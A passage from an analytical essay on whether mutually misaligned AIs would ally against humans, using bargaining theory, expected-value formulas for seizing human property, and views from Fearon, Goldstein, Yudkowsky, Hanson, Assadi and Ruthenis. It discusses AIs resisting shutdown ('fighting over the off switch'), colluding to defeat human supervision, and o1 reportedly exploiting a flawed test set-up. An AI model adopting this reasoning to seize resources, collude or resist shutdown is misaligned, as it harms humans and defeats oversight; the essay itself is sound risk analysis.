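Survivors in the model always prefer fewer partners because a partner only takes a share. That is true of the hundred mills if no one builds more, but false if the partner adds something. Suppose two AIs each have strength 5 and humans have strength 1. Each AI gets five-elevenths of the total with humans in the coalition and half without them, so both AIs would be better off keeping humans if human work made the total more than 10 percent larger. How much humans would add is a question about trade, though more capable AIs would presumably find human work less useful.

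An AI might also want more partners than the model allows because it can't measure power exactly. AI-3 does well in a group with AI-4 and humans only because AI-4 has no more than half of the group's power. If AI-3 has underestimated AI-4 even slightly, AI-4 throws out both of its partners. To guard against this, AI-3 may prefer to keep AI-5 as well and accept a smaller share. Riker argued that uncertain players recruit more allies than they need, which would help humans here because they are the extra ally that requires the smallest share.

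### When human power is almost nothing

Humans survive in two of these cases because they can tip the balance, and they lose that ability if they become slightly weaker. If their power falls from 1 to 0.9, AI-5 has more than half of the total power in the world with AI-4, and it throws out both AI-4 and the humans. In the world of AI-3, AI-4 and AI-5, the group of AI-3, AI-4 and humans falls apart because AI-4 would outweigh its two partners combined. Only the alliance of the three AIs then lasts, and the humans do not survive.

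With two AIs of unequal power, humans need at least as much power as the gap between the AIs to survive. With almost no power, they would survive only if the two AIs were almost, but not exactly, equal. Being the weakest can therefore help humans while they are still strong enough to make up the gap. An AI that expects human power to keep shrinking has less and less reason to choose humans as partners, and a bargain that attracts it now may not last through the next few years of automation.

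## Taking from humans or trading with them

Once humans are too weak to affect the balance of power between AIs, an alliance against humans may hold together, but the AIs would still need something to gain from it. They would have to compare what they could seize from humans with what they might lose by trying and what they could gain by trading with humans instead. The evidence on this comparison comes from arithmetic, economic theory and the history of wars between states.

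### What a seizure is worth

Suppose humans keep a share *h* of everything and *n* equally strong AIs split the rest, so that each AI has (1 − *h*)/*n*. The AIs could instead attack together and take the human share. Let *p* be the chance that the attack fails, which leaves the AIs with nothing. If the attack destroys nothing, each AI expects (1 − *p*)/*n* from it. For an AI that values resources linearly, meaning that twice as many mills are worth twice as much to it, the attack pays only if

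(1 − *p*)/*n* > (1 − *h*)/*n*, or more simply *p* < *h*

The number of AIs does not affect whether each would do better by taking from humans or by trading with them. Each of a hundred AIs would gain less from a seizure than each of two would, but it would also have less to lose.

If humans keep one mill out of a hundred, two AIs have 49.5 mills each. Each AI would gain half a mill by taking the humans' share and lose 49.5 by failing, so they need to be more than 99 percent sure of winning. If humans keep fifty mills, each AI has 25 and could double that, so any better-than-even chance is enough. If humans own everything (*h* is 100 percent), the AIs have nothing to lose, and any chance of success is better for them than peace. AIs are roughly in this position today, and one argument for giving them legal rights is that they would then have something to lose.

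Humans are safest under this rule when they own little, but the chance that an attack fails also depends on what humans own. If human strength matched human wealth, so that humans with half of everything defeated half of all attacks, *p* would equal *h* and the AIs would never gain by attacking. Humans are in danger when their strength falls faster than their wealth. Humans who still owned fifty mills, but relied on AIs to run and guard them, might defeat only one attack in twenty. Each of two AIs would then expect 47.5 mills from an attack and 25 from peace.

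Wars usually destroy part of what is being fought over. If an attack destroys a fraction *d* of everything, success leaves each AI with (1 − *d*)/*n*, and attacking benefits the AIs only if *p* < 1 − (1 − *h*)/(1 − *d*). If the attack would destroy at least as large a fraction as humans own, it never benefits them, even if they are certain to win.

Peace is also risky for the AIs, because humans may later shut all of them down. If the chance of that is *s*, the full condition is

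*p* < 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*)/(1 − *d*)

When humans own 1 percent and a seizure destroys nothing, a 20 percent risk of shutdown raises the threshold from 1 percent to almost 21 percent. The AIs would then be fighting mainly over the off switch, since the one mill humans own hardly matters. Humans could remove most of the motive by giving up the switch, but that would probably make an attack more likely to succeed.

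Each extra mill might also be worth less to an AI than the last. If it values resources by their square root, for example, four times as many mills are worth only twice as much to it. It would then have less reason to gamble what it already has. The table shows the highest chance of failure at which seizing the mills is still worthwhile for the AI.

| Assumption | Humans keep 1% | Humans keep 50% |
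|---|---|---|
| Linear values, no destruction, no risk of shutdown | 1% | 50% |
| Seizure destroys 10% of everything | Never pays | 44% |
| 20% risk of shutdown under peace | 21% | 60% |
| Diminishing returns (square root) | 0.5% | 29% |
| All three together | 16% | 40% |

In the square-root case, too, the number of AIs doesn't change the odds at which they would attack, but it does if an AI has no use for mills beyond a certain number. Suppose an AI can do everything it wants with ten mills, and humans keep fifty while the AIs split the other fifty. Two AIs already have 25 each and gain nothing by attacking. Ten AIs have only five each, so they would attack at any better-than-even chance of winning. An AI that needs forty mills for a single project is more dangerous. It can do nothing with 25, so it would join a two-AI seizure at almost any odds. Nobody knows which of these descriptions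 would fit a real AI.

### Why wars happen when both sides could do better

Humans who understood what each side could expect from a war could offer the AIs enough to keep them from attacking. Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of failing, the fighting would destroy 20 of 100 mills, and the winner would take the remaining 80. On average, the AIs can expect 56 mills from a war and humans can expect 24. Both sides would therefore prefer a settlement that gives humans between 24 and 44 mills and the AIs the rest.

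Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved that rational opponents always have a bargaining range like this one under three conditions. Fighting must destroy or use up something they value, they must be able to divide what they are fighting over, and neither may prefer a gamble to a sure thing with the same average value. One side's expected gain therefore doesn't fully explain a war. One also has to explain why the two sides didn't settle on the same result without fighting. Fearon considers private information, the inability to make binding promises, and indivisible goods as possible reasons.

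Private information matters because each side knows things about its own strength that it has reasons to hide or exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

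An AI that had found a flaw in the power grid's software would have the same problem, since humans would repair the flaw once the AI proved it existed. Suppose that, in the example above, the AIs believe their attack has an 80 percent chance of success, and humans believe they have a 90 percent chance of defeating it. The AIs will accept no fewer than 64 of the hundred mills and humans no fewer than 72, so no division will satisfy both sides.

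Even if both sides agree about their chances, they may not be able to trust each other to keep a deal. The most important case is when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose humans value each year nine-tenths as much as the year before, so that everything the world will ever produce is worth ten years' output. The AIs have a 20 percent chance of winning a war this year and will have a 60 percent chance from next year on. A war would cost humans the equivalent of two years' output.

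- Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 to humans.
- Next year, fighting will be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, so the AIs will have no reason to offer them more than 2.
- Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, even if the AIs give humans everything this year.

Both sides would prefer a long-term settlement, but humans attack because the AIs can't commit themselves not to use the power they will have next year. Fearon stresses that a declining side in this position fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack. AIs that expected humans to attack would have a reason to strike first.

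A first-strike advantage can have a similar effect. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to a duel. Suppose the AIs win 80 percent of the time if they attack first, but only 40 percent if humans cut the power first, and a war costs each side 15 mills. The AIs then need at least 65 mills to hold back and humans need at least 45, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves, even in 1914. He thinks they mostly shrink the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

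Sometimes making a concession changes who would win a conflict. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny Finnish islands for the defense of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed.

Fearon finds the argument from indivisible goods less convincing. Two princes can't sit on one throne, but rivals can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another one, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that even when a good is indivisible, there are deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, and the problem is committing to them. He identifies large, rapid shifts of power as the common cause of several kinds of commitment problem. The off switch looks indivisible, since humans either can shut the AIs down or can't, but the two sides could draw lots for it, provided the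 loser accepted the result.

*The Causes of War*, a university lecture, adds the costs of peace to the list. The risk of being shut down is such a cost for the AIs, but not necessarily for humans, who would get the mills back. With a 30 percent risk of shutdown, the AIs in the first example would leave humans no more than 20 mills instead of 44. Humans might still accept, because they have a 30 percent chance of getting everything. A settlement is still possible, but it is worse for any humans who never meant to shut the AIs down and can't prove it.

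### Goldstein's case that the range will fail

Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), applies Fearon's account to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He limits it to these AIs because bargaining models are of little use for wildly unequal opponents, such as humans and ants. He thinks war between such AIs and humans is a serious risk even if both sides make the best choices they can.

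Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win. Unlike many states, they have no record of earlier wars with each other. Scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, and AIs often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. The fighting might take place largely over computer networks, and biological weapons would not damage a data center. Many people might also assume that AIs will always be docile tools, put their own chance of victory at 100 percent, and so be unlikely to offer the AIs anything.

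The strongest part of Goldstein's argument concerns shifts in power. AIs tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may come to improve themselves. Rivals can sometimes adjust a deal to a gradual change, but a sudden one gives them no time. He points out that humans and AIs would be bargaining over the sources of power. A compromise that lets AIs improve themselves a little also makes them a little stronger, while one that keeps an off switch makes them weaker.

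He also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it started, and illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by choosing limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

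States limit their wars partly by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centers may be inside human cities, so humans might have nothing comparable to spare in return for the AIs' restraint.

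Given this diagnosis, Goldstein suggests that humans could measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, and give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also mentions an old proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish price lists for acts of war, which could match each human city with a particular cluster of computers. These measures would be hard to arrange, and a limit on AI improvement would itself be a bargain that the AIs would have reason to resist.

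The alliance claim needs bargains between humans and AIs to fail while bargains among the AIs succeed. His paper addresses only the first half, because it treats the AIs as one side, whether that side is a single AI, a swarm of copies, or a union of different AIs that have already reached an agreement. Many of his reasons for pessimism also apply to bargains among AIs. The paperclip AI and the staple AI would have no history of war with each other either, and either one could suddenly become much stronger. Human overconfidence and missing focal points are exceptions, the latter because two AIs could threaten each other's data centers. If sudden shifts in power are the main cause of war, an alliance of AIs should be fragile too.

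### Comparative advantage and its limits

Trade could make peace more attractive than seizure. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. They gain when each specializes in whatever it gives up least to make, a principle called the law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, in an essay that MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024).

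| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

If Freedonia and Sylvania each make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for themselves, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. Suppose Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. A superintelligence in Freedonia's position could likewise gain by leaving some work to humans.

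Yudkowsky accepts the law of comparative advantage but denies that it protects anyone. He first argues that the law guarantees the weaker party some gain from trade, but not enough to live on. For example, people stopped keeping most working horses once cars became common, because a horse's work was worth less than its hay.

If an AI could do a person's job with a machine that runs on 10 watts, it would never pay a person more than 10 watts' worth of energy for the job, but a human body runs on about 100 watts. Even if the AI had extremely valuable uses for its energy, the wage still wouldn't cover food, because the price of the energy people need for food would rise by the same factor. People would then have to live on something other than wages, such as income from property or taxes on the AIs.

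His other reply is that a stronger party may prefer to take the property. European settlers could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but they often gained more by taking the land. Suppose human work raises total output by a fraction *g*, and a seizure would end that work. If the attack destroys nothing else and peace carries no risk of shutdown, the AIs gain from attacking when *p* < 1 − (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*). If humans own 10 percent of everything and their work adds 5 percent, the threshold for *p* falls from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. If their work adds 12 percent, the AIs never gain from a seizure. Trade protects humans completely only when their work is worth more to the AIs than their property, and partially otherwise.

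People who expect trade to continue think this leaves out the costs of fighting. Several made this point in the comments on the LessWrong version of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). One commenter noted that some countries have almost no military and their neighbors still don't invade them, and that social scientists usually explain this by saying that war costs more than trade. Another replied that only 8 percent of the last 3,500 years had been entirely free of war.

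Much of the disagreement was about the values of *p* and *d*. Yudkowsky's defenders said that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone responded, and lose almost nothing. His critics doubted that it would lose literally nothing. If it lost nothing, even the smallest gain would justify a seizure, and arguments for trade would fail unless human work were worth more than human property. The defenders' assumption also removes most of the reason for an alliance, since an AI that could kill everyone with almost no losses would hardly need help against humans.

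The same discussion includes a version that does need several AIs. Suppose AIs peacefully come to produce everything while humans live on taxes and returns from capital. The AIs would all have more to invest if they stopped paying, but they would have to stop together. A commenter thought it unwise to count on superintelligences failing to coordinate, though they might prefer to keep their shared property rules.

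### A tiny share

Yudkowsky argues that if humans have nothing to trade, they can't count on AIs leaving Earth alone just because the AIs have the whole solar system to use. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with machines that collect its light. Earth catches only about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light, so the AI would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that isn't a reason for him to give it to you. Likewise, an AI that doesn't care about humans would be slightly better off without the gap.

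This argument requires an AI that always wants more. Yudkowsky thinks that training AIs to solve harder problems makes them more tenacious. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which had to break into a program during a security test in 2024. The program had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test's set-up, started the program itself and had it print the answer. He adds that a company that built an AI content with a small solar panel would consider it a failure and build another.

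One commenter's counterexample was a program trained to play the board game Hex and rewarded only for winning. It was slow to finish games it was sure to win, and its developers found it hard to speed up. How hard an AI pursues its goal therefore depends on what its training rewards. But the Hex program still won, and an AI that collected all the sunlight slowly wouldn't be much better for humans.

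*On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 post, gives a reason why an AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. The Sun contains most of the mass within about four light-years of Earth, and the theoretical limit on how much a computer can calculate rises with its energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted to turn the Sun into computers would have to supply humans with light some other way. That might take relatively little energy, since Yudkowsky estimates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, far less than the sunlight that reaches Earth.

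The threshold formula makes the tiny fraction look more hopeful. If the sunlight were all that humans had, an attack to take it wouldn't be worth a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything else. But an AI might not have to attack. It could build its collectors for its own reasons and leave no gap for that sunlight, in which case *p* is only the chance that humans manage to do something about it.

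Other commenters thought AIs might spare Earth because they care a little about humans, who already exist and whose fate an AI can't avoid deciding. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't rule this out. He says he is attacking only the idea that the size of the solar system would protect us from AIs that don't care, and that an AI that did care could keep us alive even in a small solar system. Several critics complained that he had refuted a weak argument and left the better ones unanswered.

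Another suggestion was that a superintelligence might suspect it is in a simulation that tests whether it will spare its creators, or might expect to meet alien AIs that would judge it by how it treated its creators. The gap would let so little sunlight escape that a one-in-a-billion chance of such a test would justify leaving it, if passing were worth as much as all the Sun's light. But a tester might instead reward an AI for wasting nothing, and there is no obvious way to tell which kind of tester is more likely.

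Commenters also disagreed about how much an AI would give up by leaving Earth's resources to humans. One noted that an AI would have the rest of the reachable universe as well as the Sun, which makes Earth's share smaller by a factor of perhaps 10²⁰. Another argued that extra energy early on lets an AI send out probes sooner and reach more stars before the expansion of the universe puts them out of range, so Earth's resources could be worth more than their size suggests.

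With several AIs, humans may need only one that cares about them. If each of twenty AIs independently had a 5 percent chance of caring enough, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. That AI could trade with the others for the gap, giving up less than a billionth of the sunlight. But AIs trained in similar ways might either all care or all not care, and then the chance could be close to 5 percent.

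## Whether robbing humans would undermine property among AIs

Robbing humans might weaken rules that the AIs rely on in dealing with one another. The calculations so far included the fighting, the risk of shutdown and the lost human work, but not this effect. Several writers, arguing mostly from historical comparisons, think the danger to these rules would protect humans even after human work had become worthless. A formal model of law helps to judge the argument, but nobody has tested it on AIs that own anything.

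### Who would be next

Robin Hanson made this argument in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care much less about the locals' values than about whether the locals will rob them. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans, people could live comfortably on their savings in a world they no longer understand.

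Commenters objected that the robots would exterminate everyone. Hanson replied in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that working people could do the same to retirees today, but two things deter them. Organizing it would take a lot of effort, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. And a majority that had done it once could do it again more easily, so each member would have more reason to fear the next round. He quotes a 1994 essay in which short people who kill all the tall people tonight have to wonder whether blond people might be killed next week. His optimism depends on the robots being well integrated into society and gaining power gradually, while keeping to the law at each step.

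In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett thinks it likely that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, then get jobs and trade their labor for property. One online defender of this view argues that well-run societies don't seize the wealth of everyone over 80 because younger people would wonder whether they were next. AIs may have the same worry about robbing humans, because each generation of AIs will probably become obsolete when a better one arrives, and an obsolete AI living on its savings would be in much the same position as a human.

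The comparison with old people is weaker than it looks, because people have parents they love and most hope to reach 80 themselves, whereas no AI will ever become human. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* makes the point about parents, and suggests looking instead at people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, certain foreigners and hated minorities. The post gives the impression, not based on close study, that societies treat these groups badly, but usually much better than they would without law.

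### What a precedent would cost

A robbery can still be profitable for AIs that fear being robbed next. Suppose ten equal AIs have robbed the humans and hold ten mills each, and nine of them then rob the tenth. Beforehand, each AI has a one-in-ten chance of losing ten mills and a nine-in-ten chance of gaining slightly more than one, so its expected gain is zero. If AIs value mills linearly, a precedent for robbery doesn't hurt them on average, unless it makes the mills less productive or some AIs already know that they are the likely victims.

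In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues mainly that confiscation would reduce production. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska, where private and state property is worth about a trillion dollars. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a civil war. His main answer is that Americans would stop trusting any property right, and that people who expect to lose what they build stop working and investing. After the Russian Revolution, the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, according to figures Assadi gave Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

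If robbing humans creates distrust that lowers output, a smaller fall is enough to protect humans who own less. If they own one mill in a hundred, a permanent 1 percent fall in output would cancel what the AIs gain by robbing them, but if they own fifty, output would have to fall by half.

The Russian figures don't show that robbing humans would cost AIs even 1 percent, though. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, and the Bolsheviks took property from most owners, not from one clearly marked group. Assadi's essay has a closer comparison, in which Andrew Jackson's government took the lands of the Cherokees and other tribes that had treaties with the United States. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans, because other tribes then found it harder to trust their offers, which worsened the Indian Wars. But that harm came from people who belonged to the same group as the victims. Assadi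 doesn't claim that white settlers came to trust one another's land titles less, which is the kind of loss that would have to deter AIs.

Assadi's most plausible example of a total seizure that benefited the takers is the British colonization of Tasmania. The two peoples shared no legal system, and he says there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that AIs are more likely to rob humans if a separate, very powerful society of AIs meets humanity suddenly than if many kinds of AI grow up gradually inside the existing economy.

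### Eggs and mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer these arguments in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They doubt that there will be several AIs of similar ability. Even if there were, they argue, two AIs could agree on which things belong to each of them and promise not to touch the other's things without a deal. This agreement would not require them to treat most of the Earth as human property.

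Hanson's argument implies that an AI that robbed people would look like a thief to other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn thinks he is a thief. Likewise, an AI could reliably respect the property of AIs and ignore that of humans. They also suggest that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge a partner's honesty by how it treated people.

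Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They predict that the city's human residents would end up with nearly all the real power, though nobody could say when or under what new laws. They mean the example to show that we can predict how an unstable arrangement will end without knowing how it will get there. They think a world where humans own almost everything and AIs have almost all the ability would be unstable in the same way.

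The mouse city leaves out what Hanson thinks would protect humans. The mice's ownership of the bank doesn't make any resident's house safer, so the residents lose nothing by ending the mice's rights. The mice also own most of the city, which makes robbing them far more profitable than robbing humans who own little.

Robbing humans might not undermine property among AIs, because a system of property can last even if it protects only some of the creatures living under it. Farmers have taken eggs from hens for thousands of years while respecting one another's barns. Assadi responds to the comparison with animals by borrowing Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. AIs can talk to people, but that doesn't much help humans who have nothing to offer. A better answer may be that hens never held legal titles, whereas AIs that developed under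 human law would have to cancel human property rights that looked exactly like their own.

### When others punish a theft

The two sides disagree about which thefts other AIs would punish. Powerful AIs might have no government above them, so any punishment would have to come from the AIs themselves or anyone else who could hurt a thief. In *What is Law?* (2012), the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast model how rules can hold with no government or police to enforce them.

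In their model, one seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, A and B. The seller sometimes has a chance to cut costs by giving one buyer worse goods, and only a boycott by both buyers hurts the seller enough to prevent this. Boycotts also hurt the buyers, who would rather buy from a seller who sometimes cheats than not buy at all. The buyers have different ideas about what counts as cheating, so an outside institution, such as a court or a council of elders, publishes one common standard. The institution has no power to punish anyone.

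A joins a boycott over a wrong done to B because, if A stayed out, B and the seller would infer that A no longer thought the common standard worth supporting. B would then stop boycotting on A's behalf, and the seller could cheat them both.

Suppose a buyer pays 60 for goods it values at 100, and an undeterred seller delivers something worthless one time in ten. Buying then gains the buyer 30 on average, which it loses by boycotting for one round. Ending all the cheating would gain it 10 a round. If it values each round nine-tenths as much as the one before, those gains are worth 90 in total from the next round on. The buyer will therefore join the boycott if the common standard covers at least a third of the wrongs it fears and it is sure the other buyer will join too. Buyers will accept rules that suit them imperfectly, but B won't boycott to support rules that protect only A.

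Hadfield and Weingast then consider a third buyer, C. If A and B can deter the seller on their own, the rules don't have to protect C. A and B might be members of an elite and C a peasant whom the seller may cheat freely. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, with AIs as the elite and humans as the peasants. But suppose the seller will be able to sell to only two of the three buyers next time, and each pair is equally likely. If C won't take part, a full boycott is possible only when the two are A and B, which happens one time in three, so effective rules have to protect C as well.

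The model doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows that a stable legal order can leave out anyone whose help in punishing isn't needed but must include everyone whose help is. Hadfield and Weingast prove that such orders can exist but don't explain how they emerge. Assadi treats existing property law as a focal point, which AIs would abandon only if the gains from another arrangement outweighed the burden of switching. Human law would have the advantage of already being in place.

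Suppose the paperclip AI seizes five mills from humans, and the staple AI would lose one mill's worth of trade by punishing it. If the rules that protect AIs collapsed, the staple AI would lose ten mills. The staple AI should punish the theft only if ignoring it would make that collapse more than 10 percentage points likelier. If the paperclip AI offers it two of the stolen mills not to punish the theft, the threshold rises to 30 points.

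### Unclear lines

Ignoring the theft is most dangerous for the staple AI if it is unclear who else may be robbed. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* points out that when the victims are an obviously distinct group, a robbery can look like a special case, and people are less likely to expect another. "Human" is a very clear category. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, a rule that anyone may rob humans is about as easy to apply as a rule that nobody may rob anyone, so AIs could coordinate on either.

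Mixed ownership makes the boundary between human and AI property less clear. If the paperclip AI owns a tenth of a steel company and a thousand people own the rest, canceling the people's shares means changing the same register that records the AI's. But if the register lists which owners are human, the boundary is clear again.

Other rules about who may be robbed would frighten AIs more. In the interview, Filan suggested that AIs could cut out everyone who does nothing useful and keep everyone else. Assadi replied that the weakest AIs would one day do nothing useful either, and they would have helped to establish that the strong may rob the useless. This is a good reply to a rule based on usefulness but a weaker one to a rule based on being human, because that rule would never apply to an AI, however obsolete.

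A weak AI might still doubt that the strong ones would stop at robbing humans. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler but turned against him when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish descent. Niemöller had misjudged where the persecution would end. AIs that could inspect one another's plans might be harder to surprise.

### Weaker AIs

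Assadi's case depends heavily on AIs being unequal and expecting progress to continue. He imagines A, B and C AIs, from weakest to strongest, with humans below all of them. If humans were robbed, the A AIs would see that they were next. Filan asked what would happen if the strongest AIs were sure never to become obsolete and did 60 percent of all work, while weaker AIs did 40 percent and humans did none. Assadi thought that the strongest might still leave humans alone, because frightened weaker AIs could strike or demand higher pay. If humans collect 5 percent of the world's output as rent and the weaker AIs earn 40 percent, raising the weaker AIs' pay by an eighth would cancel out what the strongest gained by taking the humans' income.

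Filan objected that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, since computers are much easier to ruin than land. He added that small, cheap AIs might always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work, so the strongest AIs would just end up replacing the ones they killed.

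Whether a weak AI would risk anything for humans depends on how much it cares about the future. Suppose taking a share of the humans' property would make it 5 percent richer now, but the precedent would add 50 percentage points to the chance that stronger AIs take everything it owns in fifty years. If it counts each year as 0.99 times as important as the one before, the expected loss is equivalent to losing about 30 percent of its wealth today, and it should defend the humans. If it counts each year as 0.9 times as important, the loss is equivalent to about a quarter of 1 percent, and it should take the property. Far-sighted AIs therefore have the most reason to protect human property, whereas in the confrontation model they had the most to gain from removing the off switch.

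### As the gap in ability grows

The protection humans get from helping to enforce property rules probably fails first. Today an AI that broke the rules would face human courts, and humans could refuse to trade with it or cut off its power. AIs that wanted these penalties available against one another would have a reason to keep protecting human property. As AIs take over the courts and power stations, human help adds less, and eventually it is worth less to the AIs than the property they could take from humans. If humans added half a mill's worth of deterrence while owning fifty mills, the AIs would lose very little deterrence by robbing them and could gain all fifty mills.

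The boundary between humans and AIs may take longer to become clear. Humans who no longer work alongside AIs are easier to treat as a separate group, and fewer AIs would have a stake in their safety as trading partners. But humans and AIs could go on owning things jointly after they stop working together, because owning shares takes no skill.

The weaker AIs' fear depends much less on what humans can do. It could continue or even grow as long as new AIs keep overtaking old ones. It would end if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, since nobody could then punish it. It might also end if every AI could be upgraded to keep pace. Assadi asked why humans couldn't then be upgraded too, and Filan replied that designers could build AIs to be easy to upgrade, while human brains didn't evolve to be.

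Even if the fear lasted, weaker AIs could respond by demanding guarantees for themselves alone. A treaty like those in the coalition examples, binding the strong AIs never to rob the weak ones, would remove most of the weak ones' reason to care what happened to humans. Without such a treaty, strong AIs could leave humans alone to show weaker ones that they don't rob the defenseless. They would give up little by doing this if humans owned one mill in a hundred, but far more if humans owned fifty. In that case, they could offer the weaker AIs a share of the fifty instead.

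## Who can take part in the bargaining

AIs could agree on a treaty that protects them from one another and gives humans nothing, even if none of them wished humans harm. Humans may be too slow, and know too little about the other parties, to take part in the talks. The main argument for this is an analogy, and most replies come from online discussions among people who study AI risk.

Thane Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) argues against a plan in which people who aren't sure that their AIs are aligned put them in situations where each has to betray somebody, for example by having one AI supervise another. The reasoning behind the plan is that the AIs have no loyalty to each other, so even by chance they would betray another AI about half the time, and humans could improve those odds because they decide where and how each AI runs.

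Ruthenis thinks this plan fails because powerful parties communicate much better with each other than with weak ones. The powerful parties can hold more rounds of negotiation with each other, and each round is another chance to defend their interests, so the final agreement favors them. If two AIs exchanged an offer every second and met human negotiators once a week, they would exchange about 600,000 offers between meetings. Ruthenis finds the same pattern among oligarchs who hate each other but still exploit the same population.

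### The tribe and the two nations

In Ruthenis's main example, two industrial nations arrive to colonize the land of a pre-industrial tribe. The nations are old enemies and hate each other much more than they hate the tribe. One member of the tribe sees an opportunity. The tribe knows the land, so it could guide one nation to the resources it wants and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection and a share of the prosperity.

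At first the offer is attractive, because the tribe asks for little and the nation is eager to hurt its rival. Ruthenis gives no numbers, but an example with numbers makes it easier to see how the offer loses value. Suppose trapping the rival is worth forty mines to the nation, the trap has a 90 percent chance of working, and the tribe wants five mines whether or not it works.

| What has happened | Value to the nation, in mines |
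|---|---|
| The tribe makes its offer | 0.9 × 40 − 5 = 31 |
| The rival suspects a trap, and its chance of working falls to 50 percent | 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 |
| A betrayal would also wreck a trade treaty with the rival, worth 10 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| The rival grows warier, and the chance falls to 40 percent | 0.4 × 40 − 5 − 10 = 1 |
| The nation gives up the trap but could still hire the tribe as its exclusive guide, worth 8 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
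| The rival offers concessions if the nation turns the tribe down | 6 |

The rival suspects a trap because the tribe has been talking to both sides and leaking what it learned, and both have noticed. It grows warier because the two nations meet many times before the tribe's next audience. In one of those meetings, the friendly nation gains a small advantage in an argument by hinting that the tribe doesn't like the rival, but the hint makes the trap less likely to work. After a few such hints, both nations know what the tribe is planning, and the rival knows what it has to outbid. The two nations then make a deal at the tribe's expense.

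The tribe could have improved its last offer by lowering its price to one mine, which would have made the offer worth seven. But it doesn't know that the rival has made a bid, and by the next audience the nations have already agreed. The rival could also have bid more. Ruthenis thinks the rival's offers would beat anything the tribe could come up with, even if the nations invited the tribe to the talks.

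He applies this to AIs by imagining a person who offers an AI two more paperclips for doing a good job today, while another AI might give it an extra star system for covering up a plot. But the human offer loses mainly because it is tiny. Being slow matters most when the offers are close, as at the end of the table. If humans offered the paperclip AI far more than the staple AI could, a few leaks and missed meetings wouldn't change its decision.

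The stronger versions of the argument, including items 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, rely on AIs that inspect one another's code or reason so similarly that each can predict the others. Ruthenis illustrates similar reasoning with two criminals whom the police question separately. If they know each other well enough, they can give the same false alibi without discussing it. A third criminal, who doesn't know them well, gives a different alibi, which exposes his lie even though nobody meant to harm him. Ruthenis thinks something like the stronger versions will probably happen, but he doesn't think the alliance claim depends on them.

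### What colonial powers did

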